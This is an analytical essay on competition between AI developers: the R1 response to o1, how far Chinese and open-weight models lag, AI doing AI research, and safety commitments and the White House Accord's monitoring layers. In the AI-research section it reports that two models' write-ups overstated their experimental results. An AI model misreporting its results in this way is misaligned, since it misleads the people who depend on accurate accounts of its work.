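OpenAI's o1 was the first well-known *reasoning model*, a model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The company published charts showing that more training and longer reasoning both improved the answers, but it kept the details of the method secret. Competitors knew that the approach worked and roughly how well, much as Google's quantum rivals would in 2026.

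DeepSeek, a Chinese company funded by a hedge fund, already had a suitable training algorithm, which it had published in February 2024 for a model that solved mathematics problems. Its paper on R1 credits o1 with introducing the approach and compares the two models throughout. DeepSeek has not published when it decided to build R1 or what its earlier schedule was, so it is unknown how much o1 sped up the work. But DeepSeek seems more likely than Google to have sped up development rather than just the release, because it had no finished reasoning model waiting. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would explain part of DeepSeek's speed.

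The lag depends on which version of o1 counts as the milestone. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, the small version of September 2024, a score of 136.6, and the full o1 of December 142.7. R1 scored 139.3 in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, so it had passed the small version and not the full one. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, seven months after the full o1. (The scores come from different editions of the index, so a difference of a point means little.)

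R1 was free to download, and Americans reacted strongly. On 27 January 2025 the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called R1 a wake-up call. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, which seems to confirm his promise, but Altman had already said in December that it would come around the end of January. The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project was not a response either, since its backers announced it the day after R1 came out and must have planned it for months.

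R1 had a clearer effect on what OpenAI disclosed. In early February 2025 the company began to show users more of its models' reasoning, and in August it released its first downloadable language models since 2019. The evidence that R1 affected safety checks is less direct. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI had cut the time some testers had from months to days, and attributed the cut to competition in general. That month OpenAI also changed its safety rules so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

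### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Developers of *open-weight* models let anyone download the finished model. The best of these models are now Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is also a rough measure of China's lag behind the United States.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
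| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

All three figures come from Epoch AI. For the last, it took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

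This rule shortens the measured lag. If the open-weight model must outscore the leading model, the average lag is six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 scored 150. The average gap in ability was eight points, which is about seven months of progress at the leaders' recent pace of 14 points a year. Epoch AI says its method may still understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and because the leading companies do not always release their best models.

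Other measurements make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. Converting that difference into months requires knowing how fast scores rise. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model up to then. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 tests Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 came third in an independent ranking, behind those two models.

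The lag seems to have grown slightly in early 2026 and may have shrunk in the summer. Epoch AI's averages stop in May, before Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2, so they don't show what happened next. The leaders' pace has changed more than the lag has. Since the first reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, so a four-month lag now means more than twice the gap in ability that it would at the slower pace.

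### AI that does AI research

AI has itself become an enabling technology for AI. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, though this does not imply an equal increase in research speed. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

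By Amdahl's law, if that 26% had taken no time, the whole would have run about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup from that work must be smaller, since Claude's work and its supervision both take time. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so 1.35 is only a rough guide.

Progress in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, offers a more direct test. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the text that follows. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical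 probability of the right continuation used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

AI assistance is one possible cause of the acceleration, and accumulated human research is another. The forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model finished around March 2026 would then have incorporated two years of ordinary human research at once. After that, OpenAI could use computing power it had previously been unable to exploit, a compute overhang that required no new kind of computer. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This fits gw's account, because any progress after a long standstill looks like a dramatic acceleration. The sample of code is also small, and OpenAI changed how its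 models divide text into pieces during the period.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, reports that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Anthropic's change may have come from the same reasoning training that helped OpenAI a year earlier, rather than from AI assistants, which many people credit. If so, Anthropic, a leading American company, took longer to get the full benefit of o1's method than DeepSeek took to release R1.

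Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, tested models' research ability by asking them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method. AI can evidently do much of the engineering in AI research, but on this single task it was still poor at coming up with the ideas.

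### Who gets the research assistant, and when

A new tool shortens a follower's lag behind the leader only if the follower gets it after a delay shorter than that lag. AI research assistants are unusual because they are both a research tool and the product being developed. A follower that has to build its own assistant gets it only on reaching the leader's milestone, so the delay equals the lag. The lag in time then stays constant while the gap in ability grows.

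A follower can catch up faster by using the leader's assistant. Suppose the follower is four months behind, the assistant makes research 1.35 times as fast, and the leader releases it after two months of private use. The lag falls to about three and a half months. If the assistant made research four times as fast, the lag would fall to two and a half months. Keeping a model private for a few months therefore changes little at present, but it would matter much more if assistants became much better.

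American developers have assistants of similar quality and sell them to almost anyone, so these tools spread quickly among them. Chinese developers have less access. OpenAI blocked users in China in 2024, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies in 2025. Chinese developers still have their own open-weight models, and they can learn from the output of American ones if they get around the restrictions. They also have fewer advanced chips. A company that can run only ten experiments gains less from an assistant that proposes a hundred, so the same tool may speed up the leader more. So far, the measured lags are consistent with a roughly constant delay and a growing gap in ability, though many other things changed over the same years.

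No quantum computer is yet powerful enough to help AI developers, and quantum computers have no clear role in AI research. AI assistants, by contrast, are already used daily and speed up programming and testing throughout the field. A developer or state that is behind can download an AI model in hours, but it would have to build or rent a quantum computer. A scarce quantum computer could in principle widen the gap between rivals more than a widely sold assistant does, but only if it were good at something AI developers need.

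### Rivals as a reason to loosen safety commitments

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its precautions could handle. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with a more flexible one (Anthropic, 2026). According to PC Gamer, Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

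This decision has a known date, explicitly cites rivals, and changed a safety commitment rather than a budget or a release date. It doesn't prove that Anthropic would have kept the promise without competitors, since the company also said that it had learned about the old policy's shortcomings. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

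In September Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer and that developers must slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. He warned against both a commercial race to the bottom and leaving AI to authoritarian powers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf was less impressed, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader does have more to gain than its followers from a rule that keeps everyone in place, but the rule would also stop it from pulling further ahead.

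The American government has mostly cited rivals as a reason to move quickly. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race and Trump's claim that the country is "leading China, and all others".

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta) put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump's administration uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI. The one-page document calls for four layers of control at each company: monitoring of its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. It mentions possible future laws but has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI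 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start". Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month.

The accord could protect safety work from competition, because a company loses less by paying for audits if its rivals must pay for them too. But it sets no limit on speed, and Gan concluded from his model of three racing companies that it would not slow them down. If every company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the companies would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, at the expense of their customers. If only one company slowed to the pace best for all three together, its rivals would cut their share for capability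 research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall about a quarter as much as it could under a common rule. These numbers depend on the same assumed scenario as Gan's other results.

Some companies have since begun to discuss limits on the speed of AI development. When OpenAI published its pretraining record on 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. He proposed common limits that no developer would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei followed his September essay with principles for legislation, which include a speed limit on self-improving AI.

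Anthropic answered OpenAI's disclosure in 12 days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the executive who had cited competitors in February published Anthropic's pretraining record and said that he was "responding in kind". He objected that the measure misses everything a model learns after pretraining, so a company could stay under a limit based on it and still make its models much more capable. This is the quickest documented response in these episodes that was clearly caused by a rival's announcement, and it sped up disclosure. Neither company has yet committed to a particular limit.
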